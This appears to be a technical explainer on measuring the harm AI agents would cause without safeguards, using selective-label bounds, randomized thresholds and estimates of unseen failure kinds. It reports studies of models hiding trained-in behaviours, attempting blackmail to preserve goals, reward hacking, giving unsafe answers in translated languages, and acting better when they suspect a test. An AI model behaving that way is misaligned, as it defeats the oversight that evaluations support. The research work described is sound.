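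Even a fixed turn limit can affect behavior if the agent knows about it. In Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment, the agents saw the current step number and earned the larger reward by lasting until the end. An agent facing 200 steps might give in sooner than one facing 20, so the first 20 steps of a longer run could differ from a complete 20-step run.

The most direct way to find out what would have happened in runs that a supervisor stopped is to continue some of them in a sandbox, as Lotan and colleagues suggest. Suppose the company continues 30 of its 90 stopped runs, chosen at random, and 12 fail. Each of these failures represents three among the 90 stopped runs, so the estimated failure rate without the supervisor is (10 + 36)/1,000, or 4.6%. Allowing for chance in the 30 continued runs gives a range of roughly 3% to 6%, much narrower than the 1% to 10% range when the outcomes of all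 the stopped runs are unknown.

The company must choose these runs at random, because continuing only those that look safe would bring back the original bias. The sandbox must also resemble the real environment closely enough that the agent behaves as it would have without the interruption. If a reviewer blocks individual actions instead of ending whole runs, the missing outcomes are a selection problem.

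## Bounding outcomes that selection keeps from being recorded

Court records have the same gap as those of a company whose reviewers block some of an agent's actions. If a judge grants bail, the court later sees whether the defendant appears for trial, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared. Such data have *selective labels* because the outcome, or label, is recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017).

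Judges try to release the safer defendants, so the failure rate among those released is a poor guide to what jailed defendants would have done. Adjusting for the charge and the criminal record helps only partly, because a judge may also react to something that isn't in the file, such as how the defendant behaves in court. Researchers call a factor an unobserved confounder if it affects both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the data.

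### Comparing judges who differ in leniency

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to compare an algorithm's choices about whom to release with those of human judges. Their method, *contraction*, takes advantage of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose each judge handles 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The method then takes five steps:

1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 900 defendants, so 900 outcomes are on record.
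2. Choose a lower release rate to study, such as the 70% of a stricter judge.
3. Have the algorithm rank the 900 released defendants by risk and remove the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700.
4. Count the failures among those 700 and divide by all 1,000 defendants. If 35 failed to appear, the failure rate is 3.5%.
5. Compare this with the stricter judge. If 50 of that judge's 700 released defendants failed to appear, the judge's failure rate is 5%, so the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

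The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants, which random assignment ensures on average. The method also assumes that the algorithm would have jailed the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. Suppose the algorithm would have released 40 of them as part of its 700. If all 40 had failed to appear, its failure rate could have been as high as 7.5%, worse than the stricter judge's. Contraction therefore works best when the lenient judge jails few people and the algorithm would jail most of them too.

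It also can't evaluate release rates above the most lenient judge's. No judge in the example released more than 90% of defendants, so the records can't show what would happen at 95%. Some researchers instead fit a trend across judges and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This assumes the trend continues among the defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that this work and a related bail study showed that algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

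### What the records show without any assumptions

A company that tests or runs an AI agent often wants to know how much harm the agent would do if nothing stopped it.

Let Y\* be 1 if a session would end in harm without a safeguard, and let D be 1 if the session finishes and 0 if the safeguard stops it. The harm rate is then

P(Y\* = 1) = P(Y\* = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0) · P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0).

The records supply everything except the last factor, which is the harm rate that stopped sessions would have had. Since it must lie between 0 and 1,

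P(Y\* = 1, D = 1) ≤ P(Y\* = 1) ≤ P(Y\* = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0).

These are *worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski began developing in 1989. They have the same form as the bounds for runs that a supervisor ends early. The distance between the upper and lower bounds is the share of sessions that the safeguard stops.

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 agent sessions. Of these, 980,000 finish, with 20 harmful outcomes, and a safeguard stops the other 20,000 before any outcome occurs. If none of the stopped sessions would have caused harm, the harm rate without the safeguard would be 20 in a million, or 0.002%. If all of them would have caused harm, it would be 20,020 in a million, or 2.002%. The upper bound is about a thousand times the lower one, although the safeguard stopped only 2% of sessions.

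A billion sessions with the same proportions would leave this range just as wide, because the safeguard would still hide 2% of the outcomes.

### How one assumption changes the answer

The upper limit of 2.002% assumes that every stopped session would have caused harm, which few people would believe. If the company instead assumes that stopped sessions are at most 50 times as risky as finished ones, it can calculate a lower limit. The harm rate among finished sessions is 20/980,000, or about 0.002%. Fifty times that is about 0.1%, so at most about 20 of the 20,000 stopped sessions would have caused harm. This reduces the upper limit to about 0.004%.

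| Stopped sessions are at most this many times as risky | Most harmful sessions among those stopped | Upper limit on the harm rate | Share of harmful sessions that the safeguard would then be stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.004% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 408 | 0.043% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 4,082 | 0.41% | 99.5% |
| No assumption | 20,000 | 2.002% | 99.9% |

The estimate of 50 depends on the assumption. Any number of harmful sessions from 0 to 20,000 among those stopped would produce the same records, so the company can't use those records to check whether 50 is right.

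The last column helps in judging whether a factor is plausible. A factor of 50 means that the safeguard stops at most about half of the sessions that would have caused harm. A company that believes its safeguard stops 95% of them should use a factor of about 1,000, which raises the upper limit more than tenfold. The limit rises because, for the same record of harm, a more effective safeguard implies that the model would cause more harm without it.

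Chance adds some uncertainty too, because a count of 20 harmful outcomes is compatible with an expected count of about 12 to 31. Allowing for this raises the upper limit with the factor of 50 from about 0.004% to 0.006%, a small change compared with the effect of choosing a different factor.

### Limiting hidden differences between similar cases

A single factor for all sessions is crude because some of the difference in risk comes from features that the company can see. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set a limit for each kind of case separately. For sessions with visible features x, the harm rate is

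P(Y\* = 1 | x) = μ(x) + π₀(x) · δ(x),

where μ(x) is the rate among finished sessions of that kind, π₀(x) is the share of them that the safeguard stops, and δ(x) is how much riskier the stopped ones are. The records supply μ(x) and π₀(x). The researcher has to choose upper and lower limits for δ(x).

The next table splits the company's million sessions into two kinds.

| Kind of session | Finished | Harmful among the finished | Stopped |
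|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Security work | 80,000 | 18 | 15,000 |

Security sessions cause harm about 100 times as often as ordinary ones, and they make up most of the stopped sessions. If the safeguard picked sessions at random within each kind, stopped sessions would still be about 8 times as risky as finished ones overall. An overall factor of 50 therefore allows stopped security sessions to be only about 6 times as risky as finished security sessions. If the company allowed a factor of 50 within each kind, the upper limit would be 0.019% instead of 0.004%. Anyone who states such a factor should also state which sessions it compares.

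Researchers can base the limits on a proxy for the missing outcome. For a rejected loan applicant, the proxy might be whether that person defaulted on a different loan. An AI company could check how often comparable requests led to harm in a product without the safeguard. Researchers still have to make an assumption about how closely the proxy tracks the missing outcome.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, which knew about defaults only for applicants who took out a loan. Changing the assumption about hidden differences substantially changed which applicants the algorithm rated as risky. When they ignored hidden differences, an existing credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones.

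They then calculated a *breakdown level*, the size of hidden difference at which this gap would disappear. The agent company could do the same. A claim that the harm rate without a safeguard is below 0.01% would fail if stopped sessions were more than about 196 times as risky as finished ones. At that ratio, the safeguard stops 80% of harmful sessions. It is easier to debate whether a safeguard stops more than 80% of harmful sessions than whether stopped sessions are more than 196 times as risky. A company that advertises a figure above 80% has already conceded that its claim about the harm rate fails.

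### Assigning the safeguard at random

The company can learn more by varying the safeguard. Suppose it randomly assigns half of the million sessions to a strict threshold and half to a lenient one.

| Threshold | Sessions | Stopped | Harmful among the finished | Worst-case range for the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.002% to 2.002% |
| Lenient | 500,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 0.005% to 0.505% |

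Random assignment gives both groups the same underlying risk, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. The company can therefore apply the range from 0.005% to 0.505% to all its sessions. The results also give some evidence about the factor of 50. The lenient group had 15 more harmful outcomes, which suggests that at least 15 of the 10,000 sessions stopped in the strict group would have caused harm. The stopped sessions would then be over 70 times as risky as the finished ones, though the difference could partly be due to chance because the counts are small.

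Economists call the randomly assigned threshold an *instrument*. Chen and colleagues explain that an instrument must change which outcomes are recorded, be unrelated to the hidden risk, and affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to stop or continue. The last condition fails if an agent detects the strict threshold and acts more cautiously.

With one more condition, an instrument can give an exact answer instead of a range. For two thresholds, the formula divides the extra harmful outcomes by the extra finished sessions:

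harm rate = 15 / 7,500 = 0.2%.

This is the harm rate among sessions that the strict threshold would stop and the lenient one would not. It equals the rate for all sessions only if the threshold's effect on whether a session finishes is unrelated to that session's risk. A useful safeguard violates this condition by design, because moving its threshold affects the sessions that look dangerous. Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions too strong in general, and derive the tightest possible ranges for cases where the assumptions fail. They also use these ranges to train classifiers, which outperformed the alternatives in numerical experiments.

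The company may not need the harm rate if it only has to choose between the two thresholds. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that allows an exact comparison. Suppose H sessions in each group would have caused harm without a safeguard. The strict threshold stopped H − 10 of these and the lenient one H − 25, so the strict threshold made 10,000 − (H − 10) needless stops and the lenient one made 2,500 − (H − 25). The difference is 7,485, because the unknown H cancels out. The strict threshold prevented 15 more harmful outcomes but also made 7,485 more needless stops, or about 500 for each additional harmful outcome prevented.

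The same work shows what a company can learn about a new safeguard before using it. If the safeguard is a program, the company can run it on old sessions to see which ones it would have stopped. Suppose the current safeguard produced the original million sessions, and a new one would have stopped 8 of the 20 harmful sessions but allowed 3,000 that the current one stopped. Only the outcomes of those 3,000 are missing, so the harm rate with the new safeguard would be between 12 and 3,012 in a million, or up to about 0.3%. The extreme case is turning off the safeguard, which would let all 20,000 stopped sessions go ahead. A human reviewer is harder to evaluate this way, because a reviewer can't decide an old case again with no memory of it.

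Less lenient safeguards can also provide useful information. Suppose a third random group of 500,000 sessions has a different safeguard, which stops 3,000 sessions but lets 60 harmful ones finish. Its range is 0.012% to 0.612%. The company can combine this lower limit with the lenient threshold's upper limit to get a range of 0.012% to 0.505%. D'Amour points out that combining systems this way gives tighter bounds than contraction, which compares with only the single most lenient one.

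If human reviewers make the decisions, their differences in leniency can serve as the instrument, provided that the company assigns cases to them at random. However, a strict reviewer may approve some actions that a lenient reviewer refuses, whereas a stricter threshold on one risk score stops everything that a more lenient one stops. Having many reviewers who each handle few cases also introduces bias, because a reviewer's measured leniency depends partly on the cases under study. *Leniency Designs* (2025) recommends an estimator that avoids this bias.

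### Asking experts to fill the gap

Another approach is to have experts judge what would have happened. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses experts' past decisions to identify cases that almost all of them would have refused, and treats those cases as if they had turned out badly. This is reasonable when the experts agree because they know something, but they can also share a mistake. Reviewers might all refuse a command containing the word "kill" when it would only have closed a frozen program.

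*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five ways to fill in missing outcomes in bail cases. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied a medical version of the problem in 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal event had occurred, so nobody could know whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery.

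The researchers then compared models that predict recovery. The first model in the table learned only from patients with known outcomes, and the second also learned from the experts' estimates.

| Measure | Known outcomes only | Strongly aligned with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Average squared error of the probabilities, known outcomes | 0.116 | 0.407 |
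| Average gap from the experts' estimates, unknown outcomes | 41 points | 5 points |

A tester who checked only how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would have thought them equally good. For patients without known outcomes, one model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. The model that matched the experts gave far less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes, and its squared error was higher than the 0.25 that results from giving every patient a 50% chance. A version that relied less on the experts had a squared error of 0.230 and differed from their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points.

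Estimates that agree with experts can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, because no later event can confirm them. If doctors are too pessimistic about some group of patients and withdraw treatment early, those patients die, and the doctors never learn from the records that they were wrong. Reviewers who always stop a certain kind of agent action could keep a mistaken belief about it for the same reason.

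### Letting stopped sessions continue

The company can also continue a random sample of stopped sessions in a sandbox, as with the runs that a supervisor ended early. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies a riskier version, in which decision-makers accept doubtful real cases partly to learn from them. When all cases look alike, the best policy is to accept them while the estimated chance of success is above a threshold that rises as outcomes accumulate. A lender who follows this policy loses money on bad loans to get the information, while a sandbox often needs only some computing time.

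Suppose the company picks 1,000 of its 20,000 stopped sessions at random, continues them in a simulation, and sees no harm. By the rule of three, the harm rate among stopped sessions is probably below 0.3%, which means at most 60 of them would be harmful. The upper limit on the overall rate falls from 2.002% to about 0.008%, without any assumption about the safeguard. About 2,900 continuations without harm would be enough to support the factor of 50 that the company previously had to assume.

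The agent may recognize the simulation and behave differently. Some sessions may also be impossible to simulate because they involve other people or outside systems. If 6,000 of the stopped sessions can't be simulated, continuing the others in simulation still leaves a worst-case limit of about 0.6%. It would be unwise to assume that these 6,000 are no riskier than the rest, since an agent can do the most harm on live systems.

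### Where AI testing has selective labels

The studies by Lakkaraju, Rambachan, Chen, Shen and their colleagues all concern decisions about people, such as defendants, borrowers and patients. Applying their methods to language models is therefore an analogy rather than an established practice, but several parts of AI testing have the same structure as these decisions.

| Who or what selects | Outcome that nobody records | Where overlap fails |
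|---|---|---|
| A content filter | What a blocked answer would have led to | Requests that it always blocks |
| A person who approves an agent's actions | What a refused action would have done | Actions that every reviewer refuses |
| A monitor that picks transcripts for people to read | Whether unread transcripts contain misbehavior | Transcripts that it never picks |
| A developer who chooses which model to release | How a rejected model would have behaved in use | Models that fail the developer's tests |

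In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) get an exact answer for their problem by making two assumptions. The first, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded. The second is that, among cases with the same visible features, those with recorded outcomes are no riskier or safer than the rest. Without restrictions on how cases are selected, they can give only a range.

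Human judges tend to violate the assumption of no hidden confounders, while automatic filters tend to violate the assumption of overlap. A judge may respond to things outside the file, so two defendants who look the same on paper can still differ in risk. An automatic filter with a fixed threshold responds only to its input, so the company can rule out hidden confounders by recording all of that input. But the filter stops every session above the threshold, so there is no overlap because no comparable session ever finishes. The company can restore overlap by randomly letting a small share of those sessions continue, preferably in a simulation.

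A monitor that picks transcripts for people to read leaves far more outcomes unrecorded than a safeguard that stops 2% of sessions. If people read 1,000 of a million transcripts and find misbehavior in 20, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.002% to 99.9% without assumptions about the unread transcripts. People learn far more about that rate by reading another 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. If none of those show misbehavior, the rate among the unread transcripts is probably below 0.3%.

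### Where the analogy with courts breaks down

A court has to work with the defendants who come before it and can either release or jail each one, whereas an AI tester can create new cases and run the same one many times, with the safeguard on and off. A tester who can reproduce the relevant conditions can therefore often get the missing outcomes by running more tests. The bounds are most useful for records from real use, where the company can't recreate the users and systems involved.

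Harmful outcomes from AI systems can also be much rarer than missed court dates. If 15% of released defendants fail to appear and a judge jails 2% of all defendants, the worst-case range runs from 14.7% to 16.7%, which is narrow enough to be useful. With the same 2% of cases missing, the AI company's range runs from 0.002% to about 2%, a thousandfold difference. Worst-case bounds alone can therefore seldom show that a serious failure is rare.

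Sessions can also affect one another more than bail cases do. D'Amour notes that comparing two live systems requires each case's outcome to be independent of decisions about other cases. A user whose request is blocked may reword it until a version succeeds, perhaps in a session with the more lenient threshold. The resulting harm would then be counted in the lenient group even though the first attempt was in the strict group, and the experiment would exaggerate the difference between the thresholds. Assigning thresholds to users instead of sessions would reduce this problem, though one person can open several accounts.

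Finally, turning off a safeguard can change what people ask for. All these methods estimate what would have happened in sessions that users started, but some users never try a request they expect the company to block. Even if the company learned the outcome of every stopped session, the harm rate could be higher once people knew the safeguard was gone.

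## Searching for new failures and estimating how many remain

The methods so far measure how often a failure happens once someone has defined it. To find failures that nobody has defined, testers have to search new conditions, and they increasingly use other AI models to do it. What a search finds can also help them estimate how much it has missed, but only among the conditions the search could have produced.

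### How automated auditing works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses two AI models to test a third, the *target*. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of something to explore, such as whether the target would resort to blackmail to preserve its goals. An *auditor* model turns the seed into a scenario by writing the target's instructions, playing the user, and making up tools and their results. If one approach leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A *judge* model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts and revise the seeds for the next round. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra used a similar arrangement.

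In early runs, several models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. The models' behavior depended heavily on how much freedom their instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models even tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Petri's first release came with results for 14 models on 111 seeds, which Anthropic said were too few to explore many edge cases. Anthropic raised the number of seeds to 181 in *Petri 2.0* (2026). Its internal audits are larger, with 2,300 sessions per model based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. In May 2026, Anthropic released a third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. This version works with Bloom, a tool that examines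 one chosen behavior in depth.

Other systems use earlier results to choose the next test automatically. *ProEval* (2026) searched for math problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash would get wrong. Its guided searches found a first failure in fewer than 8 attempts, while random generation took 11 to 27.

### How much auditors find

To measure what an auditor misses, researchers need models with known problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Unlike an auditor of a real model, the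 investigator knew there was something to find.

Access to Petri transcripts lowered the overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but changed which behaviors the investigator found. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited value here to its default seeds, many of which involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

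The scores also depend on what the auditor knows, even when the target model stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to study reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. They gave auditors the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target's answers on it. For one pairing of auditor and target, this raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. For another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

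These scores are therefore poor estimates of how often a model misbehaves in real use. Anthropic similarly notes that Petri 2.0's absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of how many seeds to include that could bring out each behavior. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack's success rate estimates a definite quantity only if testers specify which goals attackers have, how common each goal is and what counts as success.

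### The chance that the next scenario shows something new

Suppose testers run 2,000 scenarios and find 12 kinds of failure, five of which appear only once. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on estimating such quantities while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Their estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

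where n is the number of scenarios and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons. Here it is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, so about 1 in 400 further scenarios should show a new kind of failure.

This works because each scenario can be treated as if it were new and compared with the other 1,999. Exactly five scenarios showed a kind of failure that none of the others did, so a scenario chosen at random has a 5/2,000 probability of showing a kind of failure absent from the rest.

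The algebra follows the same reasoning. Let pₖ be the probability that a scenario shows failure kind k, and assume that scenarios are independent and show at most one kind each. Kind k is absent from n scenarios with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

E[missing mass] = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ.

The chance that kind k appears exactly once is n · pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these chances over all kinds and dividing by n gives

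E[f₁]/n = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 scenarios. One more scenario makes little difference. As Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) note in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, the estimate is off by at most 1/n on average.

A single estimate can still be well off. Rajaraman and colleagues show that its average squared error is approximately

(1/n) · [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)],

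where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If three kinds appeared twice, the typical error is about 0.17 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.25% is only a rough guide. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. By the version that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives, the testers could be 95% confident only that the missing mass is below about 12%.

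Ecologists also use singletons to estimate how many species remain unseen. Their Chao1 formula puts the total number of kinds at

12 + (1,999/2,000) · 5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16,

or about four more than the testers found. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains that this is a lower bound, which is accurate when all the unseen kinds are equally likely. A missing mass of 0.25% could come from four kinds that each occur about once in 1,600 scenarios, or from 5,000 kinds that each occur once in 2 million. Neither formula takes account of how harmful the unseen kinds are.

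The estimate also depends on the denominator. If 60 of the 2,000 scenarios showed a failure, the chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind is 5/60, or about 8%. Testers could therefore report the same results as 99.75% coverage of scenarios or 92% coverage of failures.

The testers would still need the rule of three if they found no failures, because f₁ and the estimate would then both be zero.

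### Software testing as species discovery

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many altered inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme treated each path through the code as a species and each input as an animal caught in a survey. In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
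|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input caused a crash. Since a crash would count as a new path, Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance of a crash. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of about 1 in 42 million after 24 hours. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. At 12 hours, the fuzzer was finding a new path about every minute and a half, and at 24 hours about every 15 minutes.

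The full campaign lasted a week, so we can check the estimated shares against its final count. The 12-hour figure implies a total of about 6,400 paths, and the 24-hour figure about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The second estimate was therefore too low, and the first was probably too high, but both were close enough to help someone decide whether to continue.

### Estimating what a language model knows but has not said

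Li, Xin and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, a 2025 project, used similar methods to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model can name. They asked for 20 theorems at a time, up to 30,000 times, and kept the answers that they could match to an outside source such as Wikipedia. To predict how many new theorems would appear in t times as many further queries, they started from

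new kinds ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …,

where fₛ is the number of theorems seen exactly s times. For t above 1, the later terms can become enormous, so a small change in the data can swing the total. The researchers therefore used a smoothed version that gives less weight to these terms.

GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. With estimated unseen theorems included, GPT-4o had the higher total, 1,189 to 1,064. A ranking based only on what testers observe can therefore be misleading, and so could a count of observed failures.

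Direct applications of these estimates to kinds of AI misbehavior are hard to find. The closest example is probably *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), which applies them to categories of software vulnerability. It treats a list as complete if estimated coverage is above 95% and the estimated number of missing categories is below one. The list of 12 failure kinds would fail the second condition, since the estimated number missing is about four.

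### When the search adapts

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed source, but a good auditor changes its approach after each discovery. Suppose the auditor in the example had responded to every new failure by writing three variations that all showed the same problem. No kind of failure would then appear only once, so the estimate would fall to zero even if the auditor had explored very little.

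Fuzzers have a similar problem because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the search, as Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, where they propose estimators that allow for this. In the image library, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the code's statements after 10 minutes. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. In more recent work, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe this bias as an obstacle to accurately estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach.

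AI testers can avoid the problem by separating the search from the estimate. They can let the auditor adapt for as long as that is useful, then freeze it, draw a fresh batch of independent scenarios and count the singletons in that batch. They can use that count to estimate the chance that another scenario from the frozen auditor would show a kind of failure absent from the batch. The earlier search may already have found some of those kinds, so to estimate the chance of a real discovery, the testers should count only the singletons that are new to them.

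Scenarios must also be independent within the batch. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes 1,500 Petri audits per model, with 100 seeds for each of 15 failure modes, and notes that scores cluster by failure mode. With so many seeds for each mode, most failures will probably appear more than once, so a low singleton count is weak evidence about other modes.

The number of singletons is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), about 19% of the responses that an automated judge labeled as failures were false alarms according to a human, and the judge missed 24% of the real failures. One unusual false alarm can add a singleton, and if there are only five singletons, that is a fifth of the evidence. With so few, a person can check them all.

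### What counts as a kind of failure

Every estimate so far depends on how testers sort failures into kinds. The same 60 failures in 2,000 scenarios can give very different answers.

| How the testers sort the 60 failures | Singletons | Estimated chance that the next scenario shows a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| All as one kind | 0 | 0% |
| Into 12 kinds, with five seen once | 5 | 0.25% |
| As above, but merging two of the singletons | 3 | 0.15% |
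| Each as its own kind | 60 | 3% |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Classifying the data by activity alone gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Under a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples in the data. They found a similar figure for hospital admissions and take this as evidence that the problem is general. But any dataset looks sparse when divided finely enough, so the 95% figure depends heavily on the chosen categories.

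People also have to choose these categories when they study AI failures. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), researchers automatically grouped the failures of a car's voice assistant, then merged related groups on the advice of an expert from BMW. This left six types, including ignoring part of a request and changing settings the driver had not mentioned.

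A more practical approach is to define a kind of failure by what would fix it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, extracted short safety rules from three existing benchmarks for AI agents, choosing rules that prevented every failure in those benchmarks. They then used a language model to generate new scenarios by listing sequences of tool calls and describing how each could go wrong. They counted a failure as uncovered if the agent still made it after receiving all the rules. More than 20% of the new scenarios produced an uncovered failure, and the share kept rising as they generated more.

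This definition suits developers because it separates failures that need new safeguards from variations on old ones. But it may overstate how many failures are new, since an agent can also fail by ignoring a rule that does apply. The main experiments used older, cheaper models, such as GPT-4o-mini, which may follow long lists of rules less reliably than current models.

### Failures that the search cannot reach

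Even with independent scenarios and sensible categories, the estimate covers only what the generator can produce. *NOVA* (2026) states that the Good–Turing estimate measures the unseen probability under the current generator. A kind of failure that the generator cannot produce therefore adds nothing to the missing mass, however common it is in real use.

More rounds of searching don't help with such failures. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves that if developers have at least a probability qₜ of finding and fixing a problem in round t, the problem survives all the rounds with probability at most

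exp(−(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …)).

With a 1% chance per round, 300 rounds reduce this limit to about 5%. If the search can't reach the problem, every qₜ is zero and the limit stays at 100%.

Most of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only predefined risks, so they search a small space. Another 33 look for new examples of risks researchers already expect, using methods such as automated red-teaming. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, so users of the others have to work out the gaps themselves.

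Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, describes one such gap, the *threat-model coverage gap*, between the people a test's designers had in mind and the people who use the system. Gaikwad compares it to the testing of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen levels by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More measurements on light-skinned people would not have revealed this difference.

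To look for the same pattern in AI, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. Gaikwad then machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and the model gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3%), including at least five in each language. The English test alone would have given a Good–Turing estimate of zero.

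The size of the effect is uncertain. An automated classifier labeled the answers, and no native speakers checked them. If the classifier wrongly flagged about one in ten safe answers in these languages, those errors could account for the whole difference. The reported significance test also assumes that the 375 results are independent, but they are not, because they come from the same 75 requests. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and cites larger studies that also found more failures outside English.

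Gaikwad also argues that automated testing alone can't close the gap, because a program that searches a fixed list of harms can't find harms missing from the list. The experiment doesn't test this claim. After a person chose the languages, automated tools handled most of the process, which took about two hours in total on a laptop. An auditor model might also suggest other languages if someone asked it what the test had left out. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if an automated attacker working from an English-centered list found local harms as often as local evaluators did.

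Until someone runs that comparison, testers can check for gaps with a second generator designed by different people. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) estimates the missing mass separately for each source, counting only the items of interest, to help decide which source to sample next. Suppose the estimate for the first generator is 0.25%, but 5% of the second's scenarios show kinds of failure that the first never found. The testers would then have good reason to keep using the second, and to doubt that the first had covered most of what could go wrong.

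## Replaying real use, and models that recognize tests

In real use, nobody is testing the model, but every scenario that a tester or an auditor model writes is a test. This matters if the model can tell the difference and acts on it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

Testers need to know how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, as well as how often the model suspects one. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs but in only 5% of real sessions. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.4%, while the rate in real use would be 9.5%. If suspicion didn't change the model's behavior, it would create no gap between the two rates, however often it occurred.

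### How often models suspect a test

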